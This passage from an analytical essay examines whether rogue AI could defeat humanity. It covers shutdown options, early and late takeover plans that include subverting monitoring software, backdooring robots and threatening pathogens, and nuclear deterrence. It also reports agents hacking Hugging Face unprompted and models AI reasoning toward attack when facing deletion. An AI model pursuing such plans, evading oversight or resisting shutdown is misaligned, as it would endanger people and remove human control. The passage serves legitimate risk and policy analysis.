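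An AI recruiting allies, however, could write to millions of people and work with the few who responded, so it would not need to win over the average person. If one person in 100,000 would do what it asked, a million conversations would yield about ten helpers, though some of the people who refused might report it. Shulman was cautious when asked about AI propaganda, saying that people resist persuasion a good deal and that none of these tools is a magic weapon. He thought it possible that persuasion would tip the balance, as one tool among many.

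### Switching it off

A rogue AI might be hard to turn off. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so shutting down one of them would not stop the model. A rogue AI could also copy itself to any other servers it could reach, and stopping it might then mean shutting down large parts of the internet.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, considers measures that the United States could take at that point, acting alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

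One way to shut down an AI would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. The effects are strong only in a small area under each explosion, and Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States alone would take 50 to 100 explosions. A metal-sided building without windows weakens the pulse inside about tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

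Another is to shut down the internet, which engineers designed to have no central switch. Vermeer looked at three places to attack it:

- Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest network companies withdrew these announcements together, most of the internet would go dark, but many of those companies are outside the United States.
- Thirteen root servers sit at the top of the system that turns names into numerical addresses. Nine of their twelve operators are American. Other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
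- Networks also meet physically at more than 1,000 exchange points, linked across the oceans by hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and the main groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but some would find other routes.

Any of these would cut people off from hospitals, banks and one another. An internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it from each machine without using the internet.

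Vermeer's last option is to release other programs against the AI. Some ("digital vermin") would copy themselves and use up the computing power it needs, while others would find and delete it. Nobody has built such tools for this purpose, and they might also escape control. He concludes that existing measures are unlikely to work reliably, and that governments need to plan together before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one.

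His pessimism applies to a late stage, when he assumes the AI has already spread around the world and can survive without human maintainers. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he expects to work better than a nuclear pulse where the authorities can identify particular targets. His study therefore shows why a protected base would matter so much once the AIs had one, but leaves open whether they could get one.

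Before then, the AIs must choose whether to stay in the data centres of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing. An AI that leaves can hide its weights almost anywhere but will find far fewer chips to run on, while one that stays can keep running many copies but its location will be publicly known. In Shulman's scenario, the AIs can stay safely because people have no idea that anything is wrong, so the scenario depends mostly on the AIs avoiding detection.

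Karnofsky guesses that people would see some warning signs, but he doubts that this would be enough. He compares a takeover to a revolt, which can break out very quickly. If AIs were occasionally caught stealing or lying, companies might make repairs and apologise but keep using them. Identifying the attacker may also be harder than noticing an attack. Participants in one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, which simulate meetings of the US National Security Council, had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need, because the answer would shape how other countries responded. A government that blames a foreign rival may retaliate against that rival and leave the AIs' data centres running.

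Switching off a data centre costs its owner money and angers its customers, so whoever decides will want strong evidence before doing so. When OpenAI's staff discovered the ExploitGym agents' message board, they saw no need to stop the test, although they would have lost only that one test by stopping it.

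## Weapons, robots and dependence on human industry

An AI that people have failed to switch off still needs electricity, chips and spare parts, all of which people supply for now. An AI that means to take over therefore has to choose when to act. If it attacks early, before there are many robots, it has to use methods that need little equipment, and it will still need people to run the power stations after it wins. If it waits, people may build robots and automated armies for it, but it has to avoid suspicion the whole time. Shulman described both options to Patel.

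### Attacking early

An early attacker has plenty of thinking power and almost no machinery, so Shulman expects it to prefer methods that depend mostly on knowledge. His version runs roughly like this:

1. The AIs break into the computers that monitor and restrain them.
2. They steal money and hire people.
3. They design a pathogen and threaten to release it. Or they release it after preparing a countermeasure, so that people who surrender live and the rest die.
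4. While governments hesitate, they have human workers and allied states build robots and factories that could eventually run without people.
5. They strengthen those allies until the alliance is too dangerous to attack.

Shulman does not think the threat in step 3 would be enough. It would give the AIs time for step 4, which is slow and needs human labor. He thinks the AIs are most vulnerable at the start, while they still depend on large server farms. Patel suggested that a very big model could not hide on a gaming computer, and Shulman agreed that size was a restriction. In his example, a model takes up 80 terabytes and each chip has 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory, so running it at all would take 500 to 1,000 chips. He expected the AIs to fit many of their abilities into smaller models, with some loss.

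The first of the five steps has the most evidence behind it. In 2026 AISI tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours for it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the first version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI, a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 and also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

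The improvement from 3 to 6 successes in ten attempts might be luck, because with 6 successes the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The longer trend is clearer. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises, which test single hacking skills. About a year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* notes that AISI told the model to attack, gave it network access, and tested it on vulnerable networks. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of a real company, Hugging Face, without being told to, but the company locked them out within days. The AIs in Shulman's scenario would also have to keep control of the computers without the owners noticing.

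The evidence for step 3 is much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off. For eight weeks the volunteers worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks.

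The volunteers with AI tended to get further before they failed. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 is compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to a large help. They had designed the study expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few volunteers succeeded, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual technique better by watching than by reading.

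The trial bears only loosely on a takeover, because a rogue AI with money could look for trained staff and the models in the trial are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as an estimate of the worst case. Brent and McKelvey (2025) had already argued, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that models could guide motivated users to biological weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote, in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A rogue AI with money and hired experts would resemble those attackers more than a novice. But Shulman's threat calls for a pathogen that could kill most of humanity, which is far harder to make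 than anything in the trial.

### RAND's extinction study

Even if the early attack went as well as it could, it might not kill everyone. Vermeer, who also examined ways to shut down a rogue AI, led a 2025 RAND study of this question, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would want to, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

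| Threat | What the team concluded | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive | People are too numerous and spread out, even for the world's 12,000 or so warheads |
| Engineered pathogens | Several together could probably kill nearly everyone they reached | Communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them |
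| Deliberate heating of the climate | A few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable | The AI would have to make the gases while evading international monitoring |

A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He concludes that causing human extinction would be very hard for an AI, though not impossible, and that it could not happen by accident.

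Citing the RAND report as proof that AI couldn't kill everyone overstates its findings, judging by the passages in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The report reaches no conclusion on whether pathogens are a likely extinction risk and does not rule it out. It calls the climate scenario "a true extinction threat" and a possible falsification of its hypothesis, but expresses uncertainty about what AI would contribute to it.

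The team identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep going without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any one of them would fail.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND had asked the wrong question, because conquerors seldom kill the whole population. It cited the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000 inhabitants. The comparison somewhat understates what an AI would need, because a German army was already in the Netherlands to accept the surrender and occupy the country. But the general point holds, since an AI that controlled humanity could take as long as it liked over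 anything else it wanted, and Karnofsky's definition of defeat already includes people who are enslaved or contained. RAND's conclusions are about extinction, which is a harder task than the restated argument requires.

### Who would keep the machines running

The most serious objection to an early attack is that AI would still need people to maintain its infrastructure. According to RAND's study, if a pandemic killed enough people, that infrastructure "would almost certainly shut down". Power stations and chip factories need constant attention, so an AI that killed the people who look after them would destroy itself too.

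In the older argument, nanotechnology solved this problem. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* lists the advantages molecular machines would give an AI besides serving as a weapon. They would stay hidden until the final strike, need no human help, take only weeks to make, and give the AI better hardware to run on than today's chips. An AI with ordinary robots would have none of these advantages. People could see its factories and attack them before they were finished, and the AI would still depend on a few data centres, which an enemy could bomb or cut off from the grid.

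The same essay imagines a world where both nanotechnology and extreme superintelligence are impossible, and sketches how an AI might still kill everyone:

1. It takes power in one country, perhaps as the adviser of a human puppet, and keeps its rule secret.
2. It builds robots that build more robots, much of it underground. Chip factories are the main difficulty, and the whole effort might take about a year.
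3. It attacks the rest of the world with many pathogens at once, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones.

Step 2 is hard to believe on that timetable. According to the essay, the robot industry would need to grow to about the size of the world economy, and the essay concedes that hiding this growth could be difficult. One country would have to multiply its output many times over in a year while importing machines and materials from neighbouring countries without their noticing.

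A better reply is that the AI could take control first and replace people later. The essay grants that an AI could rule the world without any robots if it enslaved people instead of killing them. Cotra takes a similar view. She calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if the AIs and their machinery could keep making more copies of themselves after every human suddenly died. AIs would need to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, but she finds it plausible that they could take over the world, and keep firm control of it, while people still did essential physical work.

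This reply answers the objection only if the AIs can make people work for them. Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Vietcong had outlasted the United States despite having old weapons and coming from poor societies. Shulman answered that American forces could destroy any fixed position in both wars but, given legal and ethical limits on their conduct, could not suppress an insurgency among the population. He thinks AIs would be especially good at suppressing insurgencies, because they could analyse sound and pictures from billions of smartphones.

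If there were roughly a hundred million AI copies by the end of 2027, each would have to watch about 80 people to monitor all of humanity, leaving no time for anything else. But simpler programs could do most of the sorting, and the AIs might concentrate on the workers they depended on most. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, so a hundred million copies would be enough to assign at least one to watch each of them.

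It could be hard to get good work out of these people. A frightened engineer can work slowly, or make a deliberate mistake that looks honest. People under guard would also maintain the phones and networks that the AIs use to watch them. Human regimes have run industries with forced labour, so these problems don't make such rule impossible. But an AI in this position could lose control, and it would have a strong reason to get robots as soon as it could.

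### Waiting for the robots

An AI that waits can leave that job to its future victims. Shulman's late attack begins with the same break-in as the early one, but then the AIs go on behaving well:

1. The AIs take over the software that controls them, and nobody notices.
2. Rival powers come to distrust one another's robots and armies. A country a year or two ahead in AI can put off building its own robot army, but once others catch up it feels it can wait no longer.
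3. AIs design the new factories, robots and weapons, and leave hidden weaknesses in them.
4. Robots make more robots, perhaps so quickly that within months they dwarf all the forces that people control directly.
5. A government gives its military an order, and the machines do not obey.

AIs may not need a formal army, since they would already be operating the factories. Patel thought nobody would be naive enough to give one AI access to every robot. Shulman replied that limiting access would not help if AIs had built weaknesses into the robots' software when they wrote it. Patel then offered a precedent. As he remembered it, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, revealed when he received the Turing Award that he had given himself a secret way into every Unix machine.

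This course answers the objection that AIs depend on human industry, because by step 5 the machines can look after themselves. It also lets the AIs avoid the open threats and hurried recruitment of an early attack. The great difficulty comes before step 1, while people still control the training software. During that period, Shulman says, plotting AIs have to perform well wherever people can check their work. If asked for a plan to put down a robot rebellion, they have to supply one that looks good. Training would also reward an AI for revealing evidence of the plot. He says no human conspiracy has ever faced such pressure, which is one reason he put the chance of a takeover at only one in four or five.

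Governments also have some influence over whether step 2 happens. Shulman thought all the major powers had an obvious interest in agreeing not to race, and that their failure to do so would put the robots in place.

Armies might come to depend on AI even if no AI is plotting anything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how each gain in efficiency makes AI harder to remove, until taking it out of the armed forces would leave a country unable to defend itself. In Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter, Cotra describes three stages that an industry might pass through:

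- At "adequacy", machines could produce at least something without any people. In farming, for instance, removing people would still cut output by 100%, however many tractors were left.
- At "parity", losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing the people would.
- At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Chess is already like this, since a human partner only gets in the computer's way.

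She thinks AI research might be close to adequacy, and that the production of AI, which includes everything from chip factories to power plants, will get there later. At the furthest stage, production supremacy, she writes that every country would rely entirely on an automated military, and AIs that wanted to take over the world could do so trivially. An AI could therefore attack early, late or at any point in between. The further automation has gone, the fewer people the AI would need to keep alive and obedient afterwards.

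### How far off the robots are

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. They discuss their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

Cotra and Lee both accept that factories now make humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands, and that the robots aren't much use yet. Cotra thinks their main problem is poor control, which better AI would fix. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly names control and cost as the main barriers, and holds that better algorithms and more computing would solve the control problem. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are inadequate too. Human hands are full of touch sensors and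 can pick something up without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

Lee's main evidence is how slowly simpler robots have spread. Six years before the conversation, he looked at Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunch across a university campus at four miles an hour. They seemed ready to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still far from widespread, and Lee could not say exactly why. Waymo's driverless taxis took years to go from handling 99% of situations to being reliable enough to use, and will need years more to replace ordinary taxis.

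If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year, and none of the robots wears out, the total passes 10 million after ten years, 100 million after a little over thirteen, and a billion after about seventeen. Lee allows ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. So he and Cotra disagree less about how quickly factories could expand than about when that expansion can start, and Lee does not think today's machines count as a good prototype.

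How often robots break down matters at least as much as how many there are. If a robot lasts a week, keeping one job filled takes 52 robots a year. A thousand such jobs would take 52,000 a year, which is not far from today's production, and ten million would take 520 million. Better repairs would greatly reduce these figures, so Lee wants to track robots' cost and reliability as well as their number.

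Then there are the jobs that robots do almost completely. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the remainder, because a machine bolted to the floor costs less than a humanoid. He gives the example of a mine in Chile, where someone has to be at that particular mine to do what the machines cannot. Even a small remainder could be fatal to an AI with no people left. Imagine an industry with 1,000 jobs that nobody can skip, and suppose that robots have a 99.9% chance of managing each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that they manage all 1,000 is

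0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

With a 99% chance for each job, it falls to about 0.004%.

The calculation is too pessimistic about the robots in one respect, because it gives them no way to learn a job they fail at. Lee argues that learning could be slow. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of the knowledge is in the heads of particular technicians. Cotra replied that companies will have trained AIs on that knowledge by then, because chip factories cannot keep up with demand and automating them would be profitable. She also expects AIs to become much better at learning from reading and from trial and error. If she is right, a missing skill would delay the AIs but not destroy them.

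In a late attack, the AIs might act well before they were fully self-sufficient. Cotra argues that once only thousands or hundreds of people were still needed for physical work, a few willing defectors or coerced workers would be enough. Lee thinks the number needed will stay far higher, perhaps in the millions or more, because the remaining jobs are scattered across the world. He accepts that, at least a decade before robots could do everything, an AI could in theory run a society whose workers wore cameras and earpieces and followed its orders, but he hopes people would not put up with it.

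An automated army has the same problem on a smaller scale. Besides drones that fly themselves, a force that could disobey as a whole would need machines in place of most of its soldiers and mechanics, and a supply of fuel and ammunition that people could not simply stop.

### Whether a robot industry is novel technology

The restated argument is meant to work without a decisive invention, but it may need one if the late attack depends on a robot industry that does not yet exist. Whether it does depends partly on how good the robots have to be. The test is still whether the AI's plan needs a machine that scientists doubt anyone can build.

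Some routes to a robot industry require no new kinds of hardware. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined superintelligences in a data centre controlling today's best robots as they weld and build, perhaps after first coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. Only the AI would be new in this scenario. Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

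*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which automation can pay for its own upkeep and expansion without savings from human labour. It describes this as a pattern of saving and investment "rather than a particular technological level". On that definition, an economy could break away using existing kinds of machines, if it had enough of them and kept reinvesting what they earned. However, the definition concerns money, and a profitable robot industry may still need a few human workers.

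Replacing those last people could take new technology. Lee compares the human hand to a bird. Aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that matches a bird's efficiency and can land on a branch. Living tissue also repairs itself, unlike steel and plastic, so a substitute for human workers might require a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Lee's median estimate of fifty years for self-sufficient AI is not much shorter than the sixty years or more that titotal gave for nanofactories, although titotal assumed the current pace of research and Lee allowed for better AI. If Lee is right, an AI that tried to do without people altogether would depend on technology almost as distant as the nanotechnology that the restated argument left out.

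The answer also depends on the period considered. Cotra distinguishes maintaining existing machinery from growing without limit. AIs could repair power lines and replace worn chips with existing methods, but they would need to discover new science as they exhausted one source of materials or energy after another. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), which considers machine industry in space, describes dependence on people declining in stages. The machines would at first import complicated parts from Earth and obtain only bulk materials locally. The paper estimates that the whole project would take several decades to a century.

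An AI could prevail over humanity without first replacing human workers. If it controlled governments and had enough reliable robots to guard its data centres, it could leave people running the mines until it could replace them, and anything it invented in the meantime would come after its victory. To cause human extinction in the near future, however, it would need the replacements first. Cotra thinks it might get them without humanoid robots, if superintelligent systems directed people and machines in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological devices that copy themselves. This would be much the same path as the one in Yudkowsky's DNA story.

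## How AI systems would stand against nuclear-armed states

Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes argues that AI could defeat everyone on Earth combined, but it never mentions nuclear weapons. The AIs he describes build drones, research bioweapons and take control of other people's military equipment, but he does not say whether that equipment includes missiles. He comes closest to discussing them when he writes that an AI headquarters could gain enough destructive power and human allies to make people hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many fairly small countries today.

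The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, so this is a large omission. Shulman, whom Karnofsky thanks for discussing the essay with him, said much more about nuclear weapons a year later in his interview with Patel. His remarks suggest three answers: AIs could acquire a deterrent of their own, they could be indifferent to nuclear threats, or they could take over without giving anyone a target. These answers rest on different assumptions, and some of them conflict.

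### A deterrent of its own

If AIs could protect themselves as nuclear states do, the argument would run like this:

1. The AIs hold a weapon that could do unbearable harm to any state that attacked them.
2. Leaders believe that the AIs have this weapon and would use it.
3. Leaders would rather accept an uncertain promise than certain destruction.
4. Leaders therefore leave the AIs alone while the AIs build an industry that can run without people.

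Karnofsky's headquarters does not obviously satisfy the first premise, because a nuclear state can destroy any place it can find. A factory full of drones would not stop a ballistic missile. Small countries are safe mainly because an attacker would face consequences such as war with their allies or the anger of other governments. A base that AIs had rented through a front company would have little of this protection once people knew who was running it.

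An AI could, however, rely on a host state's nuclear weapons for deterrence. North Korea, China and Russia, which Shulman suggests as partners for an escaped AI, all have them, and other states would hesitate to bomb a server farm in those countries. This would require no new technology. But the host government would control the electricity supply and could switch the AI off.

Shulman's own candidate for the weapon is a pathogen that could kill most people. He says an AI that had one would be "playing at the level of the superpowers" in mutually assured destruction. If AIs had shown that they could kill the great majority of people in every country, Shulman expects that governments would hesitate to destroy the server farms, even after learning that the AIs were misbehaving. Negotiating with such a power would be very different from dealing with a criminal. Nobody has shown that an AI could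 make such a pathogen, and the biology trials so far provide little evidence on the question.

Patel doubted that governments would give way, because the AI would obviously be buying time for its own takeover and they might rather lose most of their people than lose all power forever. Shulman replied that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and a chance to survive, and perhaps to catch up or benefit from promises that turned out to be true.

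But leaders might not regard death as certain if they attacked. Let r be the chance they give to the AI releasing the pathogen if they attack, and b the chance they give to it betraying them if they hold off. If they think the two outcomes equally bad, they should attack whenever

r < b

With b at 80%, they should hold off only if they think the AI is at least 80% likely to carry out its threat. The AI must convince the same people that it would probably kill them if they attacked and would probably treat them well if they did not. The threat is harder to believe while the AI still needs people to run its power stations, because a release that killed nearly everyone would also destroy the AI. Shulman's version with a countermeasure, in which those who surrender live, partly avoids this problem because the AI would keep some of its workers.

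Shulman concedes that the pathogen alone would not let the AI take over everything, though it would give the AI a good deal of influence and hold off many countermeasures. This fits the record of nuclear weapons, which have protected governments from invasion far better than they have helped them rule anyone else. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. An AI would face the same limit. People might believe that it would release a plague to save its last servers, but not because a government had refused to hand over a power station.

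A more serious difficulty is that the standoff favours the AI, and both sides know it. The Cold War stalemate lasted partly because neither superpower expected waiting to make it helpless. Here the AI uses the time to build robots, so a government that expects to be powerless in two years has its best chance of stopping the AI now. *Lessons from the Cold War* considers whether humanity and AI could deter each other as the superpowers did. That deterrence could last only if the AI agreed to limits on its growth and people could check that it kept to them. An AI that kept to these limits would be safe from attack, but it would not prevail over humanity in Karnofsky's sense.

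### Whether threats would move an AI

Shulman also suggests that mutually assured destruction might deter a rogue AI much less than it deters governments. Set out as premises, his reasoning is:

1. Deterrence works by threatening something that the adversary values.
2. Developers create and delete copies all the time during training, so aims that survive training probably do not depend on any one copy's survival.
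3. A group of AIs can therefore achieve its aims as long as some copies survive with the means to rebuild.
4. A nuclear attack on the other copies would not take away anything they need.

Unlike a state, an AI also has no cities full of its own citizens to lose. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, wrote that an AI could accept the destruction of 99% of its side if the enemy lost everything. The survivors could restore the rest from backups. If the AI population tripled every year, as the world's stock of AI computing roughly did in 2025, the remaining 1% would grow back to the original number in a little over four years.

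But the computing tripled in 2025 because people ran the chip factories, power stations and mines, and a nuclear war might destroy much of that industry. The survivors would then need Shulman's "seed", the facilities from which an AI could rebuild an economy. He names its size as the main limit on his argument.

The limit makes novel technology relevant again, because a seed built with today's technology would be large enough for rivals to spot and target with missiles. An AI that kept to existing tools would therefore risk losing its data centres, its chip supply and the people who maintain them. It could withstand a nuclear war only after the robot industry in Shulman's late attack existed in many places.

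While an AI still depends on human industry, people can threaten it by threatening to damage that industry. Goldstein and Salib describe a desperate state that threatens to detonate, on its own territory, a hidden nuclear stockpile large enough to cause a nuclear winter. They have human enemies in mind, but a famine that killed the engineers would also hurt a dependent AI. The threat would be believable only from leaders who thought everything was already lost. Engineers could do similar damage to the AI without killing anyone by refusing to repair the generators, though the AI might force them back to work.

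There is another way for an AI to be impossible to deter, and it needs no technology at all. Let w be the AI's chance of winning if it attacks, f the fraction of what it wants that would be left after the war, and u the fraction it expects to get if it does nothing. If it cares only about the expected result, it attacks when

w × f > u

Shulman's seed raises f, the share of what it wants that an AI would end up with if it succeeded. But an AI that expects its developer to delete or retrain it next month may put u, the share it expects if it doesn't act, near zero. Even a 1% chance of ending up with 1% of what it wants is then worth taking. Threats cannot deter such an AI, because it already expects to lose everything. But it would probably fail, since desperation doesn't improve its chances.

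Besides threatening the AI, people could lower w in the formula through better computer security and human control of weapons, which strategists call deterrence by denial. They could also raise u by giving the AI something it wants in return for good behaviour, if it has reason to trust them. Vermeer left deterring, coercing and persuading a rogue AI out of his study of technical options, but he thinks these would probably be critical parts of a full strategy.

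Shulman's second premise is also a guess about what AIs would want. An AI that did not care about its own copy might still care about something else that is easy to threaten. The agents that broke into Hugging Face cared about their test scores, and those with less left to lose were more willing to take risks. This is roughly what the formula predicts, although a test score is a very small stake compared with control of the world. Replying to the comment about 99% destruction on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author agreed that such an AI would be willing to strike with a smaller lead, and added that this depends on how easily others can threaten what it values.

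Deterrence might also work between AI factions that could not cooperate. Shulman compares them to lions with neighbouring territories. A lion that fights one neighbour may be badly hurt, which benefits the other neighbours, and the factions would have the same reason to avoid a ruinous war with one another. His argument that threats would fail is about AIs that share their aims, where any survivor could carry on pursuing them.

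The claim that AI cannot be deterred also undermines the claim that its pathogen would protect it. Governments hold back from attacking a nuclear rival because they expect the rival to hold back too. If nothing could restrain the AI, governments that left it alone would be safe only until it no longer needed them.

### Taking over without giving anyone a target

A nuclear arsenal could remain in perfect working order and still be useless:

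1. To make a nuclear threat, leaders need an enemy they have identified, a target they are willing to hit, and a quarrel that is worth a nuclear war.
2. An AI could arrange for at least one of these to be missing at every stage.
3. The AI could therefore take over without destroying a single warhead.

In Shulman's main scenario, the AI systems act in secret, so leaders have no reason to threaten anyone as long as they believe the reassuring reports they receive.

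An AI that fought through human factions would not give nuclear states a reason to start a nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear powers generally neither use nor threaten nuclear weapons in proxy wars, so the side with the stronger conventional forces can expect to win. They are writing about a state that leads in artificial general intelligence, which they describe as AI able to outperform people at most economically valuable work, but an AI that armed friendly governments in smaller countries could benefit from the same restraint. Goldstein and Salib think the United States could still credibly threaten nuclear war over an invasion of its own territory, though probably not over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A series of proxy wars might therefore bring much of the world under AI influence but stop at the borders of the nuclear states.

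A nuclear arsenal is a poor defence against political change inside a state's own borders. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with thousands of warheads intact but no target to use them against. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites this example to argue that a country with AI might outgrow a nuclear rival until the rival's government fell. An AI working through a domestic party or a friendly general might attempt something similar. But the essay also warns that nobody can reliably predict when a series of small demands will provoke a nuclear response. Leaders sometimes tolerate a great deal and sometimes react violently to something minor that touches their pride or their fear of losing power.

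Automated forces seem to offer the AI more, because the leaders would be fighting their own army. But even if the leaders lost control of those forces, as in Shulman's late attack, it is much less clear that they would lose control of their nuclear weapons. According to Goldstein and Salib, American nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, and missiles can fly on technology that 1950s engineers would recognise. A launch also still requires people. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can order one.

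Killing the president would not necessarily prevent a nuclear response either. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes an American command network with many backup people and systems, including satellites that can withstand an electromagnetic pulse and an airborne command post. According to the paper, a mass assassination of the people in line to give the order, even with much of the internet down, could not prevent retaliation and would delay decisions by minutes or hours at most.

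Nuclear forces are not completely isolated, though. The journalist Josh Keating writes in Vox's *How AI might actually start a nuclear war* (2025) that computers have been part of the nuclear enterprise from the beginning. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that an advanced AI might be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders. An AI might not need to hack those systems if it could influence the person who decides whether to launch. It could alter the intelligence a president reads, or threaten the president's life, as Shulman suggests it might do with many leaders.

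Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might spread launch authority among more people, so that one assassination could not prevent a launch. Nuclear states might also install "dead hand" systems, which fire automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded message. Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous because they raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

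They would also give an AI new weaknesses to exploit. Suppose each person with launch authority has a 1% chance of falling for a forged warning, and an attacker has a 50% chance of killing each one or cutting them off. With one such person, the chance of a mistaken launch is 1% and the chance that nobody can order a real one is 50%. With ten people, the chance that nobody can order a real launch falls to about 0.1%, but the chance of a mistaken one rises to almost 10%. These figures hold only if the ten are independent, and an AI that controlled their sources of information might fool all of them with the same forgery. A dead hand would be worse, since anyone able to block the coded message could start a nuclear war.

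The best objection to the idea that AI could avoid facing nuclear weapons is that the robots might mutiny while people still commanded the submarines and silos. But a president whose own automated army had stopped obeying would have no sensible target. The army would be at home, among the country's own factories and people, so a nuclear strike on it would destroy what the president was trying to save.

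### Hostile AI on both sides of a border

Suppose a nuclear-armed government, called the home state here, discovers a hostile AI running in data centres on its own territory and in those of a rival nuclear power. The AI has stolen money and broken into some infrastructure, but it has no pathogen and no army. The leaders are sure it is there but unsure of its goals, and they may also be unsure whether their equipment for stopping it works. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency brakes, though researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

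The closest thing to a rehearsal is a simulated cyberattack that RAND ran in 2025 with four groups totaling about 50 people, 17 of them current or former government officials. RAND first told participants that a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were taking over factories around the world.

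Identifying the culprit mattered to the players because the right response depended on who it was. If China had made the attack, they wanted to act first in places like the Taiwan Strait. If an AI had done it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up in advance, for this kind of emergency. They also wanted some way to understand the agents' motives, because the agents in the scenario did not communicate. Their ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. The players had two hours and no preparation, so the exercises are better evidence of what officials would try than of what would work.

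The home state in the example has roughly four courses open to it:

| Action | Effect on the AI | Cost to the home state |
|---|---|---|
| Cut power to its own data centres | Stops the copies there, but not those abroad | Loses the services and research that run on those computers |
| Press the rival to do the same | Could stop nearly all the copies | May look like an attempt to cripple a competitor |
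| Strike the rival's data centres with nuclear weapons | Destroys buildings, but perhaps not backups | Probable nuclear retaliation |
| Explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth | Uncertain, because buildings weaken the pulse | Damage to its own power grid, and possible retaliation |

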